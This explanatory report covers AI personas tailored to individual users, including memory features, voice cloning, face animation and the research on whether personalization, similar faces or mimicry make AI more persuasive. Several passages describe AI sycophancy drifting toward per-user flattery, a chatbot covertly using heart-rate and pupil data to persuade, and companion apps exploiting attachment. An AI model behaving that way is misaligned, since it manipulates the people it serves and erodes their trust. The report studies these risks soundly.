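# AI personas tailored to one user as a channel of influence

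## What is a persona tailored to one user, and how is it built?

An AI persona is the character a user meets in an AI system: its name, look, voice, manner and apparent history. A tailored persona is one that someone has adjusted to a particular user, or that has shifted toward that user through use. Examples include a general chatbot that keeps notes on a person's life, a character in a companion app (a product that mainly offers an ongoing emotional relationship with an AI), and a synthetic copy of a relative's voice. Tailored personas matter to AI safety and consumer protection because people respond to who is speaking as well as to what is said, and the makers of AI systems can now adapt the persona to each user.

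The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* distinguishes two ideas that public debate often conflates. Personalization means changing a system's output using information about the individual user. Personality means the system's human-like character, from its tone of voice to a complete backstory. A system can have either without the other. For example, a chatbot may store the fact that a user is vegetarian and recommend restaurants in the same flat tone it uses with everyone, or it may be sarcastic with everyone and hold no information about any of them. The two overlap in a tailored persona. One of the think tank's examples is a system that takes on an English accent because the user's internet address is in London.

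Attachment is an emotional bond that makes a person seek closeness to someone or something and feel distress at losing it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) link such bonds to persistence. A relationship with an agent that keeps its state, stores past interactions and adapts can carry more emotional weight than a single exchange with no memory.

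Influence is any effect on what a person believes or does. Persuasion by argument is only one kind, and it offers reasons that the listener can check no matter who is speaking. Much everyday influence comes instead from liking, habit or the wish not to disappoint someone. Emotional leverage is the power to change what a person does by drawing on an attachment instead of giving reasons. A rough test for it is whether the same words would lose their force coming from a stranger, as a sound calculation would not. The test is rough because relying on a particular speaker can be sensible, as with a trusted doctor. It also does not settle whether the influence is manipulation, a term with several competing definitions.

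Marketers have long tailored messages to their audiences. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* uses the term "personalized persuasion" for matching a message to its receiver's personality, preferences and needs, and traces the practice to Aristotle. A tailored persona can match both the message and the messenger to the user.

### The parts and how makers build them

A persona can match a user in the facts it mentions, its tone and personality, its voice, its face and body, and the history it appears to share with the user. Shared history has a different effect from facts. A stranger could look up that a user is vegetarian, but a persona that mentions how the user nearly gave up on the garden last spring seems to have been part of the user's life at the time.

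A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to supply information from earlier ones. The simplest way is to add a summary of the user to the text the model receives with every message. LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, a vendor's blog post, relays experiments in which Manthan Gupta found that ChatGPT's memory worked roughly this way. This is one outsider's reconstruction, and OpenAI has since changed the system.

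OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory feature developed. In 2024, ChatGPT saved a memory mainly when given a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and records useful context without being asked. The 2026 version relies on this process and updates its entries over time, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore, and the reply takes account of wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and a dislike of cramped solo seating, none of which the user mentioned in the request.

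The data used to tailor a persona can come from more than chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a memory summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details the system can still use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a topic less often but doesn't delete the source. The companion app Replika also has layered memory. Users can see some entries, while a deeper layer draws on patterns across the whole conversation history.

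Tone is simpler to tailor, since a standing instruction is often enough. ChatGPT users choose a base personality from a menu, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains how they can also set warmth and enthusiasm to more, default or less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates those controls to December 2025. OpenAI notes that a preference for serious, professional replies saved in ChatGPT's memory may override the personality the user picked.

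Fine-tuning changes the model's internal weights through further training, whereas an instruction changes only the text the model reads. A maker could in principle collect the replies one user liked and use them to train a small add-on for that user alone. The documentation of the consumer products suggests a less direct link between a user's feedback and the model. Replika tells users that upvoting a correct recollection helps reinforce it, though this may only change the stored notes. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts where the user has left that setting on, but it describes this as improving the model for everyone.

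For voice, a few seconds of audio now suffice. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a technical report on a speech model from the French company Mistral, sets out the steps:

1. The maker supplies a recording of 3 to 30 seconds. An encoder cuts it into 12.5 frames per second and turns each frame into 37 discrete codes, one tied mainly to the words and 36 to the fine detail of the sound. At that rate three seconds of someone's speech takes up about 800 bytes.
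2. A language model receives those codes, followed by the text it is to speak, and predicts the word-related code for each new frame.
3. For every frame, a smaller network starts from random noise and refines it in eight steps into the 36 sound codes.
4. A decoder converts all the codes back into audio.

The model can clone a person's voice without extra training on that person. In blind comparisons, native speakers preferred its clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial competitor, 68.4% of the time.

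Face animation has developed in a similar way. *Speech to Expression*, a project at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, animates photorealistic 3D heads from voice recordings alone, using a model first trained on many videos of real people. The startup LemonSlice sells a live version. In *Voice agents with Realtime Video*, its cofounder Sidney Primas (2026) demonstrated moving characters made from a single image. The video runs as a separate layer on top of the customer's choice of language and voice models. One photograph and a short clip are therefore enough to start building a talking likeness, though it may not convince a spouse.

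Live sensing lets a system adapt to how a user feels right now, as well as to what it has stored about them. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for companies that build voice products on its Gemini models, describes an "affective dialog" setting that adapts the reply style to the user's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* limits the setting to an older model and marks it as not applicable to the newest one, Gemini 3.8 Live, but doesn't state whether the newest model adapts on its own. In the consumer app, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025), Gemini adjusts its speech during the conversation, and users can change its speed, tone and accent.

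Reading emotion from users' faces is further from commercial use. Google's interface accepts camera images, at most one per second, but Google lists no feature dedicated to detecting emotion in them. The nearest work is in laboratories. USC Viterbi's *How AI Got A New And Improved Personality* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which on-screen virtual humans reflected a participant's personality in real time.

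### Who does the tailoring

The user often builds the persona. Replika's customers pick their companion's hair, skin tone and eye color, and they can write a backstory that steers what the character brings up. A companion whose backstory includes a love of reading may start talking about books. These users know they are designing a persona, but they may not foresee how a year of conversation with it will affect them.

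Providers, the companies that run the systems, also make personas. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* reports that in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave paying subscribers of its chatbot Grok two ready-made animated companions, Ani and Rudy. Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI* concludes that the companion features are designed to hook users. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that providers build personalization primarily because users ask for it, while recognizing that it can also lengthen sessions and turn more users into paying customers.

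A third party may do the matching without the user's knowledge. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse* reports that scammers have already used cloned voices to pose as family members in distress. Consumer Reports found that four of the six cloning services it examined took no basic steps against unauthorized cloning. According to NBC Miami, those four only asked the person cloning the voice to tick a box saying the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around that by playing prerecorded audio from a computer. Descript did better by making the speaker record a specific consent statement. Openly released cloning models have no sign-up page where such a check could go.

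A persona can come to match a user without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their replies, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters prefer agreement and praise, the training pushes the model toward both. The Future of Privacy Forum names this as a contributor to sycophancy, the habit of flattering users at the expense of candor. The effect is general at first because all users share one model. Memory can make it individual, since a model that tends to flatter can drift toward a persona that suits one user when it has notes on what pleases them.

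Who makes a persona determines whose goal it serves and who can correct it. A user who designed a companion can redesign it, but the target of a cloned voice does not know anything is wrong, and a fraudster will ignore a rule requiring disclosure. When a persona develops through drift, the provider may be unable to say what it is for, because no one ever decided. Many personas also have more than one maker. On Replika, for example, the user chooses the persona's eyes, while the company controls the model and the memory.

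### Stable and adaptive personas

A stable persona has the same character for every user. It may still use a person's name or take account of their dietary needs, but its warmth and temper do not depend on who is talking. An adaptive persona's character changes with the user. A reviewer who tests a stable persona sees roughly what the public will see, and its users can compare their experiences, while two users of an adaptive persona may be describing different characters.

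Between these lies a matter of degree, which Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, put into numbers. Their research prototype scores each user message for dominance and for warmth, for instance from 0 (very submissive) to 10 (very dominant). On each scale the assistant occupies one of several states, and each state comes with a ready-written instruction telling the language model how to behave. After every message the software recalculates the odds of moving to each state. With the weights the researchers found to work well for the assistant, the formula comes to:

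odds of next state = 0.1 × default state + 0.5 × current state + 0.3 × earlier odds + 0.1 × user's behavior

Each term spreads probability over the available states, and the terms for the default and current states give more probability to nearby states, so the character tends to shift gradually. Setting the last weight to zero gives a persona whose moods don't respond to the user. Raising it gives one that follows the user closely or, if the designer reverses the scale, one that grows meeker as the user grows more domineering. The researchers tried the system in medical education, as practice in calming tense conversations, and found that the assistant adapted to its users and that its manner changed how they behaved. Scoring messages also takes little compute, since small fine-tuned models of half a billion parameters rated them about as precisely as large ones.

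Louis Rosenberg (2025), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, imagines the same kind of loop serving a sponsor's goal. Rosenberg, who built an early augmented reality system for the US Air Force in 1992, suggests that "intellimorphic avatars" could adjust their gender, hair and eye color, clothing, accent and mannerisms to make one user as receptive as possible. They could also blend a trace of the user's face into their own, or copy a family member's voice or gestures. A sponsor sets an objective, such as getting the user to buy a certain car. The avatar tries an approach, sensors detect the user's reaction from their face, voice or pupils, and the system adjusts the approach. This repeats until the objective is met or the user walks away.

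Rosenberg is forecasting what such avatars could do without regulation, and he names no advertiser that runs one. His example is a fictional short film, *Privacy Lost* (2023), in which a husband, wife and son in a restaurant each see a different server through their AI glasses. Several of the components exist separately: voice cloning, live video characters, replies that adjust to tone, and software that changes its manner after each message. Combining them to serve a paying sponsor's goal remains a prediction.

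### One piece of advice from three speakers

An invented case shows what each layer adds. A widower asks an AI system whether to renew a film subscription he used to share with his wife. At each layer, the system advises him to renew for a year, because the annual plan costs $96 and twelve monthly payments come to $120.

A plain assistant that knows nothing about the user can offer only the arithmetic. He can check it, notice that it leaves out whether he still watches films, and turn the advice down without losing anything.

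An assistant that knows his history can add that he has watched something most Sundays since the spring, which improves the advice by giving him a reason that applies to him. The stored history also shows that the couple kept Sunday evenings for films, and the assistant could mention that instead. Both statements are true, but his viewing record helps him judge the price, while a reminder of the couple's film nights makes cancelling sadder. The effect on him therefore depends a good deal on how the system selects what to mention.

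Then the same words come in his late wife's voice. He learns nothing new about the subscription, but the voice brings decades of trust that she, not the software, earned. Refusing the advice may feel like refusing her, and he might renew just to hear her sound pleased. He might also find the voice grotesque and switch it off; people who have used commercial simulations of the dead have reacted in different ways. An auditor who checked only whether the advice was accurate would find no difference between this version and the plain one.

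It still matters who made the persona. If he built the voice himself from old voicemails, he at least knows where it came from and can delete it. If the film company supplied it, a company that profits from his answer has chosen the speaker he finds hardest to refuse. A fraudster would need only the voicemails and a fake payment page. And if a companion app had gradually adopted his wife's phrases because he stayed longer when it used them, he might be influenced without ever having asked for an imitation, and the company might not know that its app was imitating her.

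## Does tailoring the message to the person make an AI more persuasive?

Because the assistant knew the widower's viewing record, it could give him a better reason to renew. Over the past few years, researchers have tested whether personal details make AI-written text more persuasive in general, mostly with political arguments, advertisements and appeals for money. They usually find a small gain or none. In the largest set of experiments, the gain was less than half a percentage point. The best-known larger figure, 81.2%, comes from comparing an AI that had personal details with human opponents who had none.

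### The studies that raised the alarm

Software could estimate people's personalities from their Facebook likes, but the cost of having someone write a separate ad for each type of person used to limit tailoring. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used OpenAI's models to write the messages, with one-line prompts such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven sub-studies, 1,788 people judged the messages. Most also filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

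Extraverted people tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, and people high in openness preferred the one written for openness. Agreeable people showed no such preference for the ad written for them. In one sub-study with 471 participants, the researchers told some that an AI had written the ads, and told others that the AI had also aimed them at particular personalities. Neither disclosure measurably weakened the preference for matching ads.

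Most of these sub-studies compared a message written for one kind of person with a message written for another. An extravert who prefers the extraverted ad to the introverted one may like the match or dislike the mismatch, but a company deciding whether to tailor its ads needs to know how a tailored ad compares with a generic one. Only the last sub-study included generic ads. It tested 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had, and Matz and colleagues count it as further evidence for personalization.

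Matching had a weaker effect on how much people said they would pay or donate than on how they rated the messages. In one sub-study, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad. In the strictest test, 320 people each saw a single iPhone ad and a single speech on climate change. They rated matched messages higher, but the amounts they said they would pay or donate did not detectably rise. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, two samples of 440 and 804 people also rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the ads suited their own level of openness, but people may rate an ad as persuasive without changing their minds.

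*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people in the United States held live ten-minute debates online on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

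Participants who faced GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side than those who faced humans without the facts. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

That comparison changes two things at once, because an AI replaces the human and also gets the personal details. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% above the human baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so adding the details was associated with a rise of about 48.7% in the odds. The original article reported this rise as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the P value to 0.07 after finding a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs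 from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no benefit to a doubling of the odds.

The 81.2% figure is still cited as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published the month after the correction, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and describes a consensus on this. Its experiments tested only personalized persuasive texts, so the results cannot show what personalization contributed.

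### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. Each conversation covered one of 707 political issues, and the model argued for a set position over two to ten turns. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their final answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

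The experiments tested three ways of personalizing. The simplest added the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. Another fine-tuned the model on earlier conversations, together with those opinions and nine demographic and political details. The third used the same data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several candidate replies will persuade the person most. Pooled, the three methods increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the gain from personal data was about a twentieth of that.

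Other changes to the AI added more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, three methods pooled | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, in open-source models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o, compared with a 200-word message it wrote | 2.94 |
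| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of text. The reward model added an average of 0.63 points for commercial models, less than for open-source ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were more alike.

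Much of the persuasion seems to depend on how much information the model supplies. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, so the benefit of personal data was about equal to the gain associated with one and a half extra claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, persuaded people less than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

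The model also adapted its arguments a good deal to people in the comparison group of these experiments. Conversations averaged seven turns, and the model read each person's replies and answered their objections. The 0.43 points are the additional effect of giving the model a file on the person.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on personalization mixed. Some studies it cites found gains of about 3 percentage points, while others, including the Hackenburg experiments, found small or null effects. A gain of 3 points would be substantial, since the report lists total effects of 9 and 12 points for two large studies of policy issues. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and humans about equally persuasive overall. Their analysis does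 not resolve the disagreement about personalization, because only one of its 12 estimates, from the Salvi experiment, involved a personalized AI.

### Decisions and donations

People often ask chatbots about things they have no opinion on yet. To imitate this, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a city called Harborview that was considering an automatic flood barrier. The 407 participants, all from the UK, read that experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated.

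The assistant used the same prepared counterarguments with every participant. In the tailored versions, it said it would explain them through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and drew its analogies from those. In the warm versions, it praised the participant's questions and added emojis.

The plain assistant, neither tailored nor warm, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points, and warmth alone by about the same. The assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed what people decided. With each assistant, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

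Yazan and colleagues offer explanations they did not test. Tailoring made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. It may also have made the assistant look keen to persuade. When the analysis controlled for length and readability, tailoring alone no longer had a significant effect, but the experiment could not separate tailoring from length because the tailored answers were also longer. The task was also fictional, so bad decisions had no real consequences. All this is evidence against telling people that you have tailored an explanation to them, but weaker evidence about tailoring they don't notice.

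In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants could each keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among six cancer charities. The first experiment had 658 participants and the second had 642. Each charity appealed to them in a short social media post. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately tailored to a different kind of reader.

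In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts did worse. In the second, a tailored post drew 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent.

It is unclear why the second experiment succeeded. GPT-4.5's posts were the same both times, but the participants and the human writers were new. This time the writers were laypeople who wrote for readers like themselves and competed for a cash prize. Better human tailoring may have contributed, although the analysis found no significant difference between the gains for AI and human posts. AI posts raised slightly more than human ones in both experiments, with or without tailoring.

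### Hidden heart-rate and pupil data

Profiles of this kind are complete before the conversation starts. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested tailoring that adjusts each reply to a person's physical responses, at first without the person's knowledge. The Adelaide University team recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 and gave each a virtual reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure the pupils. Participants rated 20 statements on subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living, then picked four on which they had a clear view. They discussed each one aloud for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences.

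In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received data from the headset. At every turn, software calculated how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since the chatbot's last message, and sent the chatbot these figures along with resting averages. The researchers instructed the chatbot to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, the chatbot received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the headset throughout, so nothing visible changed. Each participant had one conversation of each kind before learning about the sensing and one of each kind afterwards.

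While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole session, participants' opinions shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when the chatbot used sensing. They moved at least one point toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). The researchers excluded three conversations in which the participant started out neutral.

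The 0.57-point shift would be about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twenty times the gain from personalization in the Hackenburg experiments. But with only 24 participants, the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, and the lower end is only about 1 point on the 100-point scale.

It is also unclear whether the bodily signals caused the result, because the chatbot got extra instructions along with them. In a pretest, judges found that its replies adapted to emotion in 99.6% of judgments when it had both the data and the instructions, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. This shows that the combination changed the replies, but not that the model identified anyone's feelings correctly. Sensing also made the chatbot more assertive. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing. A chatbot told to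 ask fewer questions might have received the same ratings. Giving the model someone else's heartbeat data under the same instructions could test whether the user's own signals mattered, but the researchers did not do this.

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. Persuasiveness ratings dropped by an estimated 1.57 points, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, too little to distinguish from chance. But the researchers found no evidence that sensing changed people's opinions less once they knew about it, though a study this small could easily miss such a difference. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

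Because the secret conversations always came first, the study cannot show that disclosure makes people judge more harshly but leaves them just as easy to persuade. This order was unavoidable, since participants could not unlearn the disclosure, but it means that anything else that changed halfway through could have produced the same results. People may have tired of the chatbot or got used to its methods, and they discussed a different topic each time. Ratings rose slowly before the disclosure and fell abruptly after it, so gradual fatigue is a poor explanation, but something other than the disclosure could still have caused the drop. A study could isolate the effect of disclosure by telling a random half of the participants at the start and the rest only at the end.

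### Why the results differ

The answer depends largely on what researchers compare the tailored message with. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and others in which an after-the-fact analysis suggested that personalization was the most effective strategy, but every participant had received personalized answers. When a fourth experiment added a group without them, the two groups did not differ significantly. Comparing a tailored message with a mismatched one is also a poor substitute for comparing it with a generic one, because a bad match can itself put readers off, as in the first donation experiment.

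Researchers disagree about which traits are worth matching. A study by Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages tailored to demographics persuaded people no better than untailored ones. Teeny and Matz objected that this did not prove that AI could not make tailoring work. As Yazan and colleagues summarize their argument, matching someone's age or job should do nothing if the person gives those facts little weight, and personality or moral values are a better basis for tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts defended their study but agreed that the result was not conclusive and said that it might be a lower bound on tailoring's effect.

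The 2025 experiments partly address the objection, because the model was given people's own reasons for their opinions and the gain from tailoring was still small. Those experiments did not test personality profiles, and the studies that did mostly measured how much people liked an ad.

The effect of tailoring may also depend on how the AI uses the personal information. Yazan's assistant presented fixed arguments with new analogies. GPT-4 in the Salvi debates was free to choose different arguments for different people, and the researchers suspect that it did, since its writing style hardly changed when it had personal details. It could also write only one or two sentences at each stage, so knowing which point to make could help a lot. A model that can make 25 claims in a conversation will probably reach the right one anyway. This would explain why tailoring adds less as the generic message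 gets stronger, though none of these experiments tested it by varying how much the AI could write.

Finally, the studies measure persuasion in different ways. Rating an ad highly is easier than changing a long-held opinion or giving away money. Tailoring often improves ratings without a detectable effect on choices, as with the climate speeches in Matz's strictest test. It can also affect choices without improving ratings. In the second donation experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though tailored posts as a whole raised more money. A company that tested its messages only by asking people how persuasive they were could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of tailoring.

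### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all of these participants had no earlier contact with the AI. They were recruited through a website or a university, and most spent a few minutes with a system that had no name or past and that they did not expect to use again. Its only information about them came from a form they had just filled in. Wei and colleagues chose not to include an animated character because people respond socially to a face, which would have made the results harder to interpret. Other experiments study faces and voices, and a few trials last for days or weeks, but these are separate from the research on tailored arguments.

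Most of the tasks were also open attempts to persuade, in which the AI argued for one side and a participant who disagreed lost nothing by saying so. A companion that someone has confided in every evening for a year can also influence them through emotional leverage, without any argument. The International AI Safety Report notes that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find it persuasive, and that growing attachment could increase its influence further. The 0.43 points measure how much personal facts add to an argument from a stranger, not how much harder it is to refuse a companion one has grown fond of.

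## Does a familiar or similar face, voice or manner add influence?

In almost all the experiments on tailored arguments, personal details changed what the AI wrote but not how it looked or sounded. A maker can also make the AI itself resemble the user or someone the user knows. An avatar that includes some of the user's own facial features is supposed to seem trustworthy without the user noticing why, whereas a clone of their mother's voice matters because the user knows whose voice it is.

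Early experiments found that resemblance to the user made people more trusting and easier to persuade, but stricter experiments have mostly not found this. There is much less evidence on resemblance to a familiar person. Two small studies used cloned voices of a lecturer and of online creators and found little effect. Fraudsters have had more success with cloned voices of relatives, but their victims believed the voices were real.

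### Faces blended with the user's own

The broadest explanation for the appeal of a similar face is similarity-attraction, the tendency to like people who share one's attitudes, traits or looks. A narrower one comes from evolutionary biology. According to a rule proposed by William Hamilton, helping a relative pays off genetically when

r > c/b

where r is the degree of kinship, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative. For full siblings r is one half, so the help must be worth more than twice what it costs. People can only favor relatives they recognize, and a face like their own might be a clue. Giang, Bell and Buchner, in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, also describe a simpler possibility, called transference. People grow up among relatives who look like them, and their feelings about those relatives may carry over to strangers with similar faces.

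In 2002, the psychologist Lisa DeBruine tested whether people are more likely to trust faces that resemble their own. Students played a game in which they decided whether to trust other players, and she had blended some of the players' photographs with the student's own face. According to McMaster University's *Facing the truth*, students trusted the lookalikes more than two-thirds of the time and other unfamiliar faces half the time. Another 24 students, whose own features were not in the photographs, saw the same images and showed no such difference. DeBruine also tried blends with celebrities such as Ben Affleck and concluded that resemblance, rather than familiarity, increased trust.

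Students in her 2005 follow-up found lookalike faces trustworthy but tended to reject them for a short-term relationship. This fits the kinship explanation better than a general liking for similar faces, since people tend to avoid sex with relatives. The University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* reports that none of the students had realized their own features were in the pictures.

Giang and colleagues object that DeBruine got her most reliable results with a method that could detect even a tiny effect. Participants had to choose the most trustworthy of several versions of one averaged face. The versions differed only in whose features DeBruine had mixed in, so participants had no other basis for choosing. In everyday life, people usually know more about someone before deciding whether to trust them.

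In a more realistic test, Giang and colleagues had 58 students play an investment game with 40 virtual partners, whose faces appeared one at a time. Half the faces were blended with 40% of the student's own face, and the other half with 40% of another participant's. Independent raters thought the students looked more closely related to the faces blended with their own than real parents and children did to each other. The researchers excluded two women who recognized themselves.

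The students remembered the lookalikes better, but they didn't invest more with them, like them more or expect them to be more honest. A sample of 58 could miss a small effect, but the same game had previously detected the effects of a smile and of a likable face, so the method can detect some effects of this kind.

Political campaigns would have an obvious use for this technique. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (2008), Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues reported three studies of separate elections over three years, in which they blended the faces of more than 1,000 American voters into photographs of candidates. They concluded that voters rely partly on facial similarity, even in high-profile elections. Giang and colleagues reviewed this research and were unconvinced. By their count, only one of the experiments found a straightforward preference for the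 similar candidate. The others found effects that appeared only under particular conditions and did not replicate reliably.

Rosenberg forecasts sales avatars with a little of the customer's face blended in. This forecast therefore relies on an effect that may be too weak to matter outside the laboratory.

### Copied movements

People tend to like someone who subtly copies their posture and gestures, a finding known as the chameleon effect. *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether a computer character could benefit from it too. *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that 69 students wore a virtual reality helmet and listened to a character argue for a campus security policy for 195 seconds. For half of them, the character repeated their own head movements four seconds later, and for the rest, it replayed the previous participant's.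 Students rated the copying character as more persuasive and more likable, although they knew it was a computer. The researchers excluded the eight students who noticed the copying from the analysis.

*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) describes a similar experiment in which people and avatars took turns describing photographs. The avatars copied people's head and torso movements after a delay of one or three seconds. At one second, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying, compared with 1 of 26 at three seconds. Among the 50 who noticed nothing, copying slightly increased rapport but had no detectable effect on trust. The evidence on rapport was weak, because the data were only about three times as likely if copying affected rapport as if it didn't.

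Hale and Hamilton then registered their methods and predictions in advance and repeated the test with 40 new participants. They had a 99% chance of detecting an effect on rapport as large as the earlier one. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. They also measured how often participants in a virtual maze approached each avatar and followed its advice, which is closer to real influence than a rating. Copying made no significant difference to either measure.

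A designer could also choose the wrong kind of copying. When someone moves their right hand, a copier facing them can move the left hand, like a mirror image, or the right hand, which is the anatomical match. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports that anatomical copying had negative social consequences.

### Matched personality and shared opinions

Around the time of these first experiments on faces and movements, researchers tried matching a computer's voice to the listener's personality. In *Does computer-generated speech manifest personality?* (Nass and Lee, 2000), introverts and extraverts heard a synthetic voice that sounded either introverted or extraverted read the same five book reviews on a shopping site. *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?* (Nass and Lee, 2001) reported that people preferred the voice that matched their personality. They also thought better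 of the reviews and the reviewer when the voice matched, even though it was obviously a machine's.

Synthetic voices of that era could only caricature an extravert. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) instead used cloned voices of four real people, the most introverted and most extraverted man and woman in an earlier group of volunteers. In the study, 146 students listened to five-minute recordings about job burnout. Listeners' own extraversion had no significant overall relationship with how much they liked the first voice they heard. Among those who heard an introverted voice first, extraverts liked it more than introverts did. This is the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts, but the researchers had not predicted it and treat it as exploratory.

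Listeners liked the extraverted woman's voice more than the introverted woman's (3.35 versus 2.79 out of 5). But each personality had only one male and one female speaker, so they may have liked that particular woman's voice rather than its extraversion. A company may do better to choose a voice that most people like than to match the voice to each customer.

In text conversations, agreeing with the user has a clearer effect than sharing their temperament. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK talk with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. They told the model to be introverted or extraverted, and to argue for or against a proposition on the topic, choosing both instructions at random.

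People trusted the model more, and found it more competent, warm and persuasive, when it shared their opinion. The correlations between people's own views and these ratings were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Matching personality did not help. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may struggle to keep a conversation going.

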